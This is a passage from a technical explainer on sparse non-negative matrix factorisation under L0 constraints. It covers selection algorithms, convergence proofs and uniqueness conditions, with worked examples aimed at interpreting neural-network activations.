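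In the earlier example with activations (2, 2, 0) and features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the plain update never quite reached the correct answer of (2, 0). If a selection step first sets the second coefficient to zero, the update goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) in one step. If selection instead removes the first coefficient, the update stays at (0, 1) forever, with a squared error of 6. The update multiplies the first coefficient by a ratio of 4, but the coefficient stays at zero because it is already zero. The update therefore keeps the support (the set of non-zero positions) that selection chose, even when a different support would fit better.

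Step 2 sets W back to 1 because a neuron dropped from a feature in the first round could otherwise never return to it. Every neuron can then be selected again in each round, while H carries over what the algorithm has learned so far.

Peharz and Pernkopf published a longer version in 2012. The framework also accepts solvers other than the multiplicative updates, such as alternating non-negative least squares, according to *NMF with l0-sparseness constraints*, a page from their group, the Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory. Shafran and colleagues took their selection step for language models from this version, but changed it to keep the largest entries by absolute value.

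Peharz and colleagues tested NMFℓ0-W on the ORL faces, the badly aligned photographs on which plain NMF finds no facial parts. They learned 25 features with 33, 25 or 10 per cent of the pixels in each. They then ran Hoyer's method with its sparseness set to the average value that their own features had reached. The fit is the ratio of signal to error in decibels, so higher is better:

| Pixels per feature, NMFℓ0-W | Hoyer's sparseness, both methods | Pixels per feature, Hoyer's method | Fit, NMFℓ0-W | Fit, Hoyer's method |
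|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.54 | 52% | 14.73 dB | 15.07 dB |
| 25% | 0.60 | 43% | 14.57 dB | 14.95 dB |
| 10% | 0.73 | 19% | 13.89 dB | 14.28 dB |

As in Hoyer's tests, the features became more local as the sparseness rose, and neither method seemed sensitive to the starting point over ten runs. NMFℓ0-W was about seven times as fast as Hoyer's method. Its squared error was 8 to 9 per cent higher, but Hoyer's features used between 1.6 and 1.9 times as many pixels, so the test doesn't show which method fits better with the same number of pixels. Tightening the limit from 33 to 10 per cent of the pixels raised the squared error of NMFℓ0-W by about a fifth.

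### A limit on each input

For the columns of H, the five-neuron example showed that keeping the largest coefficients can pick the wrong features. NMFℓ0-H, the other algorithm of Peharz and colleagues, therefore builds up the description of each input one feature at a time. They call this step non-negative matching pursuit. With every feature scaled to length 1, it goes as follows for one input:

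1. Take the whole input as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Multiply each feature by the residual, entry by entry, and add up the products. The sum measures how well the feature matches the residual.
3. Add the feature with the highest sum to the support. If no sum is positive, stop.
4. Refit the coefficients of all the features chosen so far, using repeated multiplicative updates.
5. Subtract the new reconstruction from the input to get the next residual, and return to step 2 until the support has L features.

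Ordinary matching pursuit can also select features that have a negative inner product with the residual, and its refitting can produce negative coefficients. Steps 3 and 4 prevent both.

After coding every input in this way, NMFℓ0-H updates W and H in turn for several rounds and rescales the features to length 1 each time. Sparseness maintenance keeps the supports fixed during these rounds. The algorithm then uses the improved features to choose new supports.

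Choosing one feature at a time is fast, but the first choice can be wrong, and the pursuit never removes a feature once it is chosen. Take the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), an input of (3, 3, 0) and L = 2. The sums are 3, 3 and 4, so the pursuit starts with the third feature. It then adds one of the others, say the first. The best coefficients are 3.6 for the third feature and 0.6 for the first, with a squared error of 1.8. The first two features together would have reproduced the input exactly.

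Peharz and colleagues compared their pursuit with a method by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, which runs Hoyer's L1-penalised updates, keeps the L largest coefficients and refits them. They generated 100 datasets from 300 features over 250 dimensions, with ten features active in each input, and gave both methods the true features. With 1,000 iterations, the L1-based method always had the lower error. It also identified more of the active features when L was below 11, while the pursuit identified more when L was 11 or higher. But the L1-based method took about 40 times as long. When Peharz and colleagues cut it to 25 iterations to match the pursuit's running time, it performed poorly.

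NMFℓ0-H was also tested on learning the features itself, against non-negative K-SVD, which updates one feature and its coefficients at a time. Both used the new pursuit to select features. On the synthetic data, NMFℓ0-H converged faster and ended with a slightly lower error. The result was similar for two minutes of speech, stored as a table of 513 frequencies by 5,656 moments. There, its error after 25 iterations was about 1 per cent lower on average across 20 combinations of k (100 to 500) and L (5 to 20). Updating all the features together therefore mostly improved speed.

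### One winner per input

If L = 1, each input is a multiple of a single feature, and the factorisation becomes a form of clustering in which inputs that share a feature belong to the same cluster. K-means, the standard clustering method, adds the constraint that every non-zero coefficient is 1, which makes each feature the average of its cluster. In *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Clustering*, Kim and Park write k-means as a matrix approximation with special constraints and show that relaxing some of them leads to NMF.

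Because the coefficients are free, the inputs (2, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 0) fit the feature (1, 1, 0) equally well, whereas k-means might put them in different clusters. For network activations, this groups inputs by which neurons are active and in what proportions, while H records the overall strength.

Orthogonal NMF also limits each input to at most one active feature, because it requires the rows of H to be perpendicular. Non-negative rows are perpendicular only if no two of them are non-zero for the same input. Conversely, any H with one winner per input has perpendicular rows. *Unsupervised segmentation of low-contrast multichannel images* applies orthogonal NMF to microscope images of unstained tissue, and imposes orthogonality by minimising the number of non-zero coefficients per pixel. This is sensible when the aim is to assign each pixel to one type of tissue.

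The assumption is less suitable for text. Input 3 of the opening example, the program with French comments, needs one unit each of the French and code features. With one winner, keeping either feature leaves a squared error of 1.5, so the choice is arbitrary and half of the description is lost.

### Searching for the best support

For a given W, once the support (the set of features with non-zero entries) is known, finding the best description of an input with at most L features is an ordinary non-negative least-squares problem. Choosing the support is harder because k features have (k choose L) possible supports of size L. With 20 features and L = 10, there are 184,756.

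The online notes *Exact Sparse ℓ0 Nonnegative Least Squares* give a short argument that this problem is NP-hard. Choosing L features is known to be NP-hard when coefficients may be negative. Adding a sign-reversed copy of every feature turns that problem into a non-negative one, so a fast solver for the non-negative problem would solve both. The notes add that k is usually small in matrix factorisation, which makes an exact search worth trying.

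In *Exact Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares*, Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues use a branch-and-bound algorithm called arborescent to choose which L of the k features to keep. The algorithm first fits the input with all k features and sorts them by coefficient. It removes the feature with the smallest coefficient, refits, removes the next one, and so on until L features remain. It then goes back and tries other removals, looking for a set of L features with a lower error than the first.

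Removing a feature can never reduce the error, so the search can skip most supports. Suppose the best candidate so far has an error of 5, and removing feature 7 alone raises the error to 6. Every support without feature 7 must then have an error of at least 6, so the algorithm can ignore those supports. In the example where matching pursuit failed, the fit with all three features is (3, 3, 0), so removing the third feature immediately gives the exact answer.

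Nadisic and colleagues tested arborescent on random problems with 20 features, ten of them active. With clearly distinct features, 1,000 measurements per input and no noise, every method found the true support in all 100 cases. When the features were close to being mixtures of each other, arborescent still found the support every time, while two greedy methods similar to matching pursuit found it 3 and 23 times. An L1 penalty found it 16 times with a fast solver and 96 times with a slow, precise one.

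The support that fits the data best may not be the true one. With 20 measurements, 5 per cent noise and overlapping features, arborescent had the lowest error of all the methods but recovered the true support in only 11 cases out of 100. With so little data, the noise made a wrong support fit better than the true one.

The search also becomes slow as k grows. With 60 features, 30 of them active, there are more than 10¹⁷ possible supports. Arborescent examined 183 combinations on average and took 14 seconds per input, on clean data with distinct features. At that speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 16 days, and the search for H would have to be repeated after each update of W. Exact selection is therefore practical for a small k, or as a check on a faster method.

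### Sharing a budget between inputs

A fixed limit per input is also a problem because inputs differ in complexity. A token in a technical sentence might involve ten features and a comma only two. Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Biobjective k-Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares*, note that this makes the limit hard to choose when there are many inputs. They extended the arborescent algorithm to return the best solution for every number of features. The extension is small because the search already goes through all the larger sets of features before it reaches the smaller ones.

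Nadisic, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares*, use these lists of solutions to divide a limited total number of non-zero entries in H among the inputs. Their algorithm, Salmon, first finds the lowest error each input can reach with zero features, one feature, two features and so on. It then starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly allocates some of the non-zero entries to the input where the error falls most per added feature.

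Suppose inputs A and B share a budget of four features. With zero, one, two and three features, A has errors of 100, 30, 10 and 2, and B has errors of 40, 5, 4 and 4. The first feature goes to A, where it reduces the error by 70, and the second goes to B, where it reduces the error by 35. The remaining two go to A, where they reduce the error by 20 and then 8, because another feature for B would reduce its error by only 1. The total error is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 10 + 4 = 14 if each input had two features.

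Allocating the budget this way is almost optimal. Nadisic and colleagues proved that, given the lists of errors, the total error exceeds the minimum by at most the largest error that any single input has with no features. With thousands of inputs, this is a negligible share of the total. The excess can arise only at the end, if the best remaining step needs more features than the budget has left. In their experiments, the allocation was provably optimal in 19 of 22 runs.

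They tested Salmon mainly on hyperspectral images, which record the brightness of each pixel at many wavelengths, so that a pixel is a mixture of the materials in it. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the data. "Greedy" is a form of matching pursuit, and "exact" is arborescent:

| Data | No limit | Greedy, fixed limit | Exact, fixed limit | Greedy, shared budget | Exact, shared budget |
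|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper (k = 4, L = 2) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.18 | 5.73 | 5.71 |
| Urban (k = 6, L = 2) | 7.67 | 8.97 | 8.27 | 7.76 | 7.71 |
| Cuprite (k = 12, L = 4) | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| CBCL faces (k = 49, L = 3) | 12.04 | 13.12 | over time limit | 12.30 | over time limit |

On all three hyperspectral images, greedy selection with a shared budget had a lower error than exact selection with a fixed limit. On Cuprite it was also much faster, taking 32 seconds against 784. Part of the advantage in error comes from using more non-zero entries, because a fixed limit leaves entries unused in pixels that need fewer than L materials. A further run on Jasper removed most of this effect by setting the budget to 1.8 materials per pixel, about what the exact method had used with a fixed limit. The exact method's error was then 5.74 per cent, compared with 6.18 for greedy selection.

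For the CBCL faces, Nadisic and colleagues arranged the table so that the limit was on how many features each pixel could belong to. The equivalent for a network would be a budget for how many features each neuron can belong to, with polysemantic neurons allowed more than others. On another set of faces, photographed under different lighting, fixed limits produced noisy features with pixelated regions, while the shared budget separated the lighting directions more cleanly.

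W was fixed beforehand in all these tests, so they concern the choice of coefficients and not the discovery of features. Wu and colleagues learn both W and H, with a separate budget on each. They alternate between the factors, rank the entries by how much the error would rise without them, and refit the winners with non-negative least squares. In one test they mixed 20 simple shapes of 10 by 10 pixels into 100 noisy images. With a budget on W alone, their method recovered all but two of the shapes, while NMFℓ0-W found rough versions, many hard to tell apart. Yang (2026), in *Generalized Geometry Block Proximal Linearized Method for Multiblock Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization*, also applies L0 constraints to NMF. His method adapts how it measures step size to the problem, and it outperformed several earlier algorithms on every dataset and rank he tried.

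## Do the algorithms converge to a good solution?

NMF algorithms can guarantee descent, stationarity or global optimality, which differ greatly in strength. Descent means that no update raises the error. Stationarity means that the factors approach a point where, to first order, no small permitted change to W or H lowers the error. Global optimality means that no other permitted choice of factors gives a lower error.

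Reducing the error at every step does not guarantee a good solution. The error could fall from 2 to 1.5 to 1.25 and so on, halving its distance to 1 each time, and never drop below 1, even if an error of 0 is possible. A stationary point can also be a poor solution. If every entry of W and H is zero, changing either factor alone leaves their product at zero, so the point is stationary even though it reconstructs none of the data.

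### No fast algorithm can promise the best factorisation

Vavasis (2007) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that exact NMF is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a non-negative matrix X of ordinary rank k equals WH for some non-negative W and H with k features. Minimising the error is at least as hard, because an exact factorisation exists exactly when the lowest possible error is zero.

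Vavasis's proof restates the factorisation as a geometry problem. The data become points, and the features become the corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions) that must contain all the points and fit inside an outer shape set by the sign constraint. The basic building block is a square of side 1 with points at (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles contain these points and fit inside the square, one pointing left and one pointing right. Vavasis used the choice between them to represent a true-or-false variable, and linked many such choices to encode a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard.

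Keeping k small helps only with the exact problem. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for exact NMF that runs in polynomial time for any fixed k. Its approximate version limits the error but doesn't guarantee the lowest error. Finding the lowest squared error is easy for k = 1, but the case k = 2 stayed open until September 2026, when Colbrook posted an AI-generated proof that it is NP-hard. *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) proves that this case remains hard even if X contains only whole numbers of moderate size. The proof converts any network into a matrix whose lowest error can be used to work out the size of the network's largest group of points that are all linked to each other.

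These results concern the worst case. For instance, k = 2 is easy whenever the best approximation without sign constraints has no negative entries. But an L0 constraint adds a second hard problem, since choosing the best L features for an input is NP-hard even when W is known. Practical algorithms only improve a starting guess, so their solution can depend on that guess.

### Why multiplicative updates never raise the error

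The proof of descent uses the same device as Hoyer's proof for the L1 penalty. Take one input x with current coefficients h′, keep W fixed, and let F(h) = ½‖x − Wh‖². The slopes of F at h′ are g = WᵀWh′ − Wᵀx. Lee and Seung replace F by an auxiliary function:

G(h) = F(h′) + Σ_a g_a (h_a − h′_a) + ½ Σ_a D_a (h_a − h′_a)², where D_a = (WᵀWh′)_a / h′_a

G contains no products of different coefficients, so we can minimise it over each coefficient separately. The minimum is at h′_a − g_a/D_a, which equals h′_a × (Wᵀx)_a / (WᵀWh′)_a, the multiplicative update.

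G equals F at h′. To see that it is never below F, write each change as a proportion of the current coefficient, h_a − h′_a = h′_a u_a. Then

G(h) − F(h) = ¼ Σ_a Σ_b (WᵀW)_ab h′_a h′_b (u_a − u_b)²

No term of this sum is negative, because WᵀW has no negative entries. It follows that

F(new) ≤ G(new) ≤ G(old) = F(old)

The same argument applies to W, with the roles of W and H swapped. The argument fails if W has negative entries, so semi-NMF needs a different update for H.

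In the earlier example with activations (2, 2, 0), the first two updates reduce the squared error from 2 to 0.89 and then to 0.42.

### Entries that get stuck at zero

Lee and Seung also wrote that repeated updates are guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal factorisation. Lin's *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* explains why showing that the error never increases does not prove this. At a stationary point, the slope of the error with respect to every positive entry must be zero. For an entry at zero, the slope may be positive, since the entry cannot go any lower, but not negative, because raising the entry would then reduce the error.

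Multiplicative updates cannot enforce the condition on zeros because they cannot change a coefficient that is already zero, a problem usually called zero locking. When selection removed the wrong coefficient for the input (2, 2, 0), the update stayed at (0, 1) forever. This point is not stationary. The slope of the objective with respect to the first coefficient is 1 − 4 = −3, so increasing that coefficient would lower the objective.

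Starting with positive numbers only partly avoids the problem. In exact arithmetic the entries stay positive, provided X has no empty rows or columns. They can still approach zero, where G is undefined because h′_a appears in a denominator, and on a computer rounding can turn a tiny entry into an exact zero. Gonzales and Zhang reported runs that failed to approach a stationary point, but Lin thought numerical inaccuracy might be the cause. *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) still treats the question as open for the squared error, and notes that the difficulty is greatest for sparse data, where many entries should end at zero.

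Lin repaired the algorithm instead. The step size in the multiplicative update, H_aj / (WᵀWH)_aj, is zero when H_aj is zero. If the slope is negative and the entry is below a tiny number σ, Lin computes the step size as though the entry were σ. He also adds a tiny number to the denominator and rescales the columns of W at each iteration to keep the factors bounded. With σ = 10⁻⁸, the stuck coefficient in the example rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and then roughly quadruples with each update while it is small, so it takes about a dozen updates to become large enough to matter.

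Lin proved that the sequence of factors produced by the modified updates has at least one limit point and that every limit point is stationary. On three sets of images, the error after 50 seconds was only 0.8 to 1.4 per cent higher than with the original updates, which completed more iterations in that time.

Gillis describes a simpler repair, which resets a zero entry to a small positive number whenever the objective's slope with respect to that entry turns negative. Another option is to keep every entry above a small positive floor. *Distributionally Robust and Multi-Objective Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) notes that the limit points are then stationary for the problem with the floor and close to stationary points of the original problem.

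All these repairs conflict with winner-take-all selection when applied to the whole of W. NMFℓ0-W relies on zero locking to keep the entries that selection set to zero at zero, and the repairs would make them nonzero again. The repairs are safe only for H and for the entries of W that selection kept.

### A gradient step followed by selection

Bolte, Sabach and Teboulle (2014), in *Proximal Alternating Linearized Minimization for Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, developed an algorithm, PALM, that handles the L0 constraint directly. Suppose W may have at most L non-zero entries in total. With ‖·‖ as the square root of the sum of squared entries, PALM updates W as follows:

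1. Set c = γ‖HHᵀ‖, for some γ greater than 1.
2. Take a gradient step, U = W − (WH − X)Hᵀ/c.
3. Set the negative entries of U to zero, keep the L largest of the rest, and use the result as the new W.

It then updates H in the same way, with c = γ‖WᵀW‖ and the new W.

With H fixed, the curvature of ½‖X − WH‖² is at most ‖HHᵀ‖ in any direction, and c is larger than this. A quadratic with curvature c that touches the objective at the current W therefore lies above it everywhere else, as G did. The permitted matrix that minimises this quadratic is the one closest to U, which is the matrix that selection produces. Each update of W lowers the objective by at least ½(γ − 1)‖HHᵀ‖ times the squared distance that W moves. The objective cannot fall below zero, so the moves must shrink towards zero.

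Even if the moves keep shrinking, their total length could be infinite, as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is. Bolte and colleagues rule this out using the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat a function can be near its critical points. Functions and constraints built from polynomials have this property, including the squared error and a limit on the number of non-zero entries. The total length is then finite, and W and H converge to a single critical point, whereas Lin's result allows several limit points.

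The theorem assumes that the factors stay bounded and that neither shrinks to zero. Setting a minimum for c removes the need for the second assumption. The factors aren't guaranteed to stay bounded, because multiplying W by 10 and dividing H by 10 leaves the error unchanged. The general form of the theorem also covers a separate limit for each column of W, since selection within each column is still an exact projection. *Inertial Proximal Alternating Linearized Minimization (iPALM) for Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (Pock and Sabach, 2017) adds momentum to the method, again proves convergence to a critical point, and tests the new version on sparse NMF.

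Cruder steps have a better convergence guarantee than solving for each factor exactly. Bolte and colleagues point to Powell's finding that exact alternating minimisation can cycle forever when a step has more than one best solution.

PALM is called "globally convergent" because the whole sequence converges to a critical point, not because it reaches the global optimum. Under an L0 constraint, a critical point is a particularly weak solution. The slopes of the kept entries must be zero, but the condition does not test whether the right neurons were kept. It covers only small changes, and if a feature already uses its full allowance of neurons, replacing one means removing a weight altogether.

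### When the largest weights are the wrong ones

Consider two neurons and two features, with one neuron allowed per feature. Suppose the least-squares W, without any limit, reproduces X exactly:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

W may have negative entries here, as in semi-NMF. Let HHᵀ have rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which means that the two features are equally strong overall and mostly active on the same inputs. If w is the row of W for some neuron, setting that row to zero adds w HHᵀ wᵀ to the squared error:

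- without neuron 1: 1² + 1² − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2
- without neuron 2: 0.9² × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 3.078

Keeping the entry with the largest absolute value in each column keeps neuron 1 for both features and drops neuron 2, which adds 3.078. Keeping neuron 2 for both would add only 0.2. Giving each feature a different neuron and refitting the weights would add 0.344 under either assignment. The selection rule therefore gives the worst of the four supports, because neuron 1 has large weights whose contributions nearly cancel whenever both features are active.

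Selection can also fail without negative weights. If the first row is (1, 1) instead, selection again keeps neuron 1 twice, which adds 3.078, whereas keeping a different neuron for each feature and refitting the weights adds 0.344.

The failure depends on some inputs activating both features. If no input activates both, the off-diagonal entries of HHᵀ are zero, and removing a weight adds its square times the squared length of that feature's row of H to the squared error. All the weights in a column share the same row of H, so dropping the smallest is the best choice for that column, and no column affects another. Truncating the unconstrained fit therefore gives the best support for the given H.

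PALM would not necessarily escape from the bad support. Suppose it is applied to the table above with c = 2 and without the sign constraint on W. If W starts with neuron 1 kept for both features, the gradient step gives neuron 2 weights of 0.855. These are smaller in magnitude than neuron 1's weights of 1 and −1, so PALM keeps neuron 1 and the error stays at 3.078. If W starts with neuron 2 kept, the error stays at 0.2. If W starts at 0 with the same H, the gradient step gives neuron 1 weights of only 0.05 and −0.05, and PALM selects neuron 2. PALM can stay at either support, but it can never move from an error of 0.2 to one of 3.078.

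### Restarts and repeated truncation

Peharz and colleagues state without proof that NMFℓ0-W converges to a local minimum if it runs enough updates in each round. This is plausible within a round, because the multiplicative updates never raise the error once selection has fixed the support. A solution that is the best for its support is also a local minimum of the constrained problem, provided every feature uses its full allowance of nonzero entries. But each new round resets W to ones and selects the support again, and no descent argument covers that step.

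A restart can even lose a perfect solution. Suppose neuron 1 has activations (10, 20) on two inputs and neuron 2 has (9, 18). With k = 2 and one neuron per feature, the error is zero when each neuron has its own feature, with a weight of 1 and the neuron's activations as that feature's row of H. The next round resets W to ones, and the updates then give both features a weight of 0.53 on neuron 1 and 0.47 on neuron 2. Selection keeps neuron 1 for both features, which leaves neuron 2 without one and raises the squared error from 0 to 405. The remaining updates change nothing, and every later round makes the same selection.

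Two exactly proportional neurons are an extreme case, and ten runs on the ORL faces from different starting points gave similar results. Still, it makes sense to keep the best factors from any round rather than the last ones.

Truncation after a least-squares step has the same weakness. For language models, Shafran and colleagues compute W by least squares and then keep only the largest entries in each column. An algorithm that repeats this cut after every least-squares step is not guaranteed to reduce the error. In the example with the negative weight, it could start from neuron 2 with an error of 0.2, reduce the error to 0 with the unrestricted fit, and then raise it to 3.078 with the cut. The convergence theorem for PALM does not apply either, because it requires the projection to follow a gradient step of limited size, and here the projection follows a full least-squares solution.

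It takes little computation to measure how much the error rises when the unrestricted least-squares W is cut to a sparse one. For a given H, no sparse W can have a lower error than the unrestricted W, so a better choice of neurons could lower the error by at most the amount of this rise. If the rise is small, the support is nearly as good as any other for that H. If it is large, the user can refit the kept weights or try other supports, but would still not know whether a different H allows a better fit.

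## When is a sparse factorisation unique?

Even if an algorithm always reached the lowest possible error, a different pair of factors might reach the same error. Suppose a researcher factorises a layer's activations exactly and finds a feature for French text. If a second exact factorisation has no such feature, the exact fit alone is no reason to think the network uses the first set of features. She would need other evidence, such as an experiment in which changing the feature's activity changes how much French the model writes. If only one factorisation fits, the fit itself is evidence for its features, provided the activations really are sums of k such features.

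A survey by Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, gives an example of extracting five topics from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known uniqueness guarantee, spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method designed to have a unique answer under mild conditions returned five clean topics, including the scandal, a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas. A non-unique factorisation would be expected to produce mixed topics, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

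The reason is a line of algebra. For any invertible k by k matrix Q,

X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

The columns of WQ are mixtures of the original features, and they fit the data just as well. If X has ordinary rank k, every other exact factorisation with k features has this form. Constraints on the factors exclude every Q that would violate them. They can never exclude a Q that only reorders the features or multiplies them by positive numbers, so the factors are called identifiable if no other Q is left.

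### The factorisation as a cone

Each input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If X = WH, every input lies inside the cone of non-negative mixtures of the features. Since W has no negative entries, the cone must also stay inside the positive orthant, the region where no activation is negative. In 2003, Donoho and Stodden described NMF as a search for a cone that encloses the data and fits inside the orthant. The features are unique if only one cone with k edges does both.

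The factorisation in the opening example is unique. Its features are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so a mixture with coefficients a and b is (a, a + b, b). If a or b were negative, the activation of neuron 1 or neuron 3 would be negative too, so the cone cannot be wider. It cannot be narrower because the purely French input and the pure code input lie on its two edges.

If the data contain only mixed texts, with activations (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), the French and code features still reproduce them exactly. The two inputs themselves would also work as features, as would any pair with one feature between French and the first input and the other between code and the second. One researcher could therefore report a feature for French and another a feature for "mostly French with some code", both with zero error.

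With three features, dividing each input's activations by their sum puts all the inputs on a plane, where the cone becomes a triangle. The square in Vavasis's hardness proof is a picture of this kind, and its two possible triangles correspond to two different factorisations of the same table. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) describes when and how such alternatives arise, which helps in searching for them.

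### Inputs that contain a single feature

The simplest condition is separability. H is separable if, for every feature, at least one input contains that feature and no other. These pure inputs lie on the edges of the cone, so the data show directly where the edges are.

Pure inputs are easy to find in principle. Once duplicates are removed, they are the only inputs that are not non-negative mixtures of the others. A researcher can test each input with non-negative least squares, keep those that the others cannot reproduce, and use them as the columns of W. Arora and colleagues proved that a separable factorisation can be found in time polynomial in the size of the table and the number of features, although exact NMF is NP-hard in general. Their version of the condition applies to the other factor and requires each feature to have a neuron that belongs to no other feature. Swapping the rows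 and columns of X turns one version into the other.

Pure inputs alone do not make ordinary NMF unique, because a wider cone may still fit inside the orthant. In the example with two mixed texts, the inputs are pure if the texts themselves are taken as the features, but the French and code features also fit the data. The factorisation is unique if W is separable too. W is separable in the opening example, since neuron 1 belongs only to the French feature and neuron 3 only to the code feature. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), which studies when some features are unique even if others are not, notes that most datasets do not satisfy separability in both factors. Network activations probably don't either. A French word also has a grammatical role, a topic and a position in its sentence, so it is hard to imagine a token that activates only a feature for French.

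Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorisation is unique for some data without pure inputs. Their example is a collection of images of an object with several movable parts. If each part in each position has a pixel of its own, and the collection includes every combination of positions, NMF recovers the parts even though every image contains all of them.

### Inputs that are spread widely enough

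The sufficiently scattered condition requires only inputs that are fairly close to pure. With three features, each input is a point in a triangle whose corners are pure inputs, and its position shows its shares of the three features. H is sufficiently scattered if the smallest convex shape around the real inputs contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and the shape's boundary touches the circle only where the circle meets the triangle's sides.

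Suppose there are three features and six inputs. Each input is a mixture of two features, with one input for each choice of main and minor feature. The condition holds if the main feature makes up more than two thirds of each mixture, so 70/30 mixtures satisfy it but 60/40 mixtures do not.

For k features, the circle becomes a cone made up of all the non-negative vectors x with

x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k ≥ √(k − 1) ‖x‖

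The non-negative mixtures of the columns of H must include this cone. A second, technical requirement excludes cases where they only just include it. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that the factorisation is unique if X has rank k and the columns of H and the rows of W are both sufficiently scattered. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) calls this one of the most relaxed sufficient conditions known for plain NMF.

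It is still difficult for both factors to satisfy the condition. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), H typically does because it is sparse, but in many applications W is dense and doesn't. This is a reason to make W sparse, since zeros in W put neurons on the faces of the orthant, where fewer alternative cones can contain them. The neurons must also be well spread over those faces, so zeros alone aren't enough. Checking the condition for a given matrix is NP-hard.

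If H is sufficiently scattered but W is dense, an extra rule can still make the factorisation unique. The minimum-volume method requires each column of H to sum to 1 and chooses the W whose columns enclose the smallest volume, by minimising det(WᵀW). If W has rank k, the answer is unique. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy data. It requires the inputs to cover a somewhat larger cone, defined by replacing √(k − 1) in the formula above with a smaller number p. For three or more features, every sufficiently scattered H covers such a cone for some p, and the difference between p and √(k − 1) acts as a safety margin against noise.

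### How many zeros are enough?

Sparsity can also guarantee uniqueness by itself. In an early attempt to show this, *First Results on Uniqueness of Sparse Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, Theis, Stadlthanner and Tanaka proved that Hoyer's projection step has a unique solution and that his algorithm finds it. They also gave first uniqueness results for the factorisation as a whole, which can have several solutions even when each step of an algorithm has only one.

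Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, proved a precise theorem that needs no sign constraints. Suppose that X = WH exactly, that X and W have rank k, and that each input contains at most L features, with L smaller than k. For each feature, consider the inputs that do not contain it. These lie in the subspace spanned by the other k − 1 features. The factorisation is unique among all those with at most L features per input if, for every feature, this subspace contains at least

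⌊k(k − 2)/(k − L)⌋ + 1

inputs, of which any k − 1 are linearly independent. The brackets mean rounding down. Linear independence means that no input in the group is a weighted sum of the others, and it ensures that the inputs are well spread over the subspace.

With 100 features and at most ten per input, the theorem requires, for each feature, 109 inputs that don't contain it. The same input can count towards every feature it lacks, so if each input contains exactly ten features, the minimum is 122 inputs in total. An earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues required inputs for every combination of ten features, or about 190 trillion inputs in total. If each input may contain up to 99 of the 100 features, the newer theorem's requirement rises from 109 to 9,801 inputs for each feature.

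The proof is a counting argument:

1. Take the inputs that lack feature a, and suppose that another valid factorisation exists in which none of the k subspaces is the one these inputs span.
2. Each of those subspaces can contain at most k − 2 of the inputs, because any k − 1 of them would already determine the original subspace. Together, the k subspaces therefore contain the inputs at most k(k − 2) times.
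3. In the other factorisation, each input still lacks at least k − L features, so it must lie in at least k − L of the subspaces.
4. With more than k(k − 2)/(k − L) inputs, these two counts contradict each other. Every valid factorisation must therefore contain the original subspace.

The same holds for every feature, so all k subspaces are fixed. Each feature is then the only direction shared by all the subspaces of inputs that lack one of the other features.

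The positions of the inputs matter as well as their number. For three features with at most two per input, the theorem requires four inputs without each feature. Cohen and Gillis constructed nine inputs, three without each feature, that have two different factorisations, which disproved a different published theorem. They also showed that nine inputs are enough if four lack one feature, three lack the second and two lack the third. Randomly placed inputs would almost never form the ambiguous arrangement, so real data may need fewer inputs than the theorem requires. However, the theorem assumes exact data and no more features than neurons.

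Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, prove uniqueness using a different count of inputs. They require each column of H to sum to 1, which makes the features the corners of a solid shape that encloses the data. If X has rank r, every face of this shape must contain at least r distinct inputs, spread widely enough to determine the face. No other face of the data's convex hull may contain as many inputs as these do. W is then unique among factorisations that meet these conditions. They require one more input on each face than the r − 1 implied by the sufficiently scattered condition, but the inputs need not be scattered across the whole shape. W may have negative entries, and the number of features may exceed the rank of X.

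One of their examples has data on the edges of a hexagon, which several triangles can enclose. The minimum-volume rule gives the smallest triangle, which has two inputs on each side. Counting the inputs on the sides gives a larger triangle, with three on each side. Each rule has a unique answer, but the answers differ, so a claim that a feature is unique is relative to a rule, and someone has to argue that the rule suits the network. *BLISS* (2026), a paper on identifying linear systems from sparse inputs, describes a result that combines the two ideas, in which minimising a volume recovers both factors when H is sparse and satisfies certain geometric conditions.

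### What negative entries allow

In semi-NMF, W may have negative entries, so the feature cone no longer has to stay inside the orthant and any wider cone will do. For features w₁ and w₂ with rows h₁ and h₂ in H,

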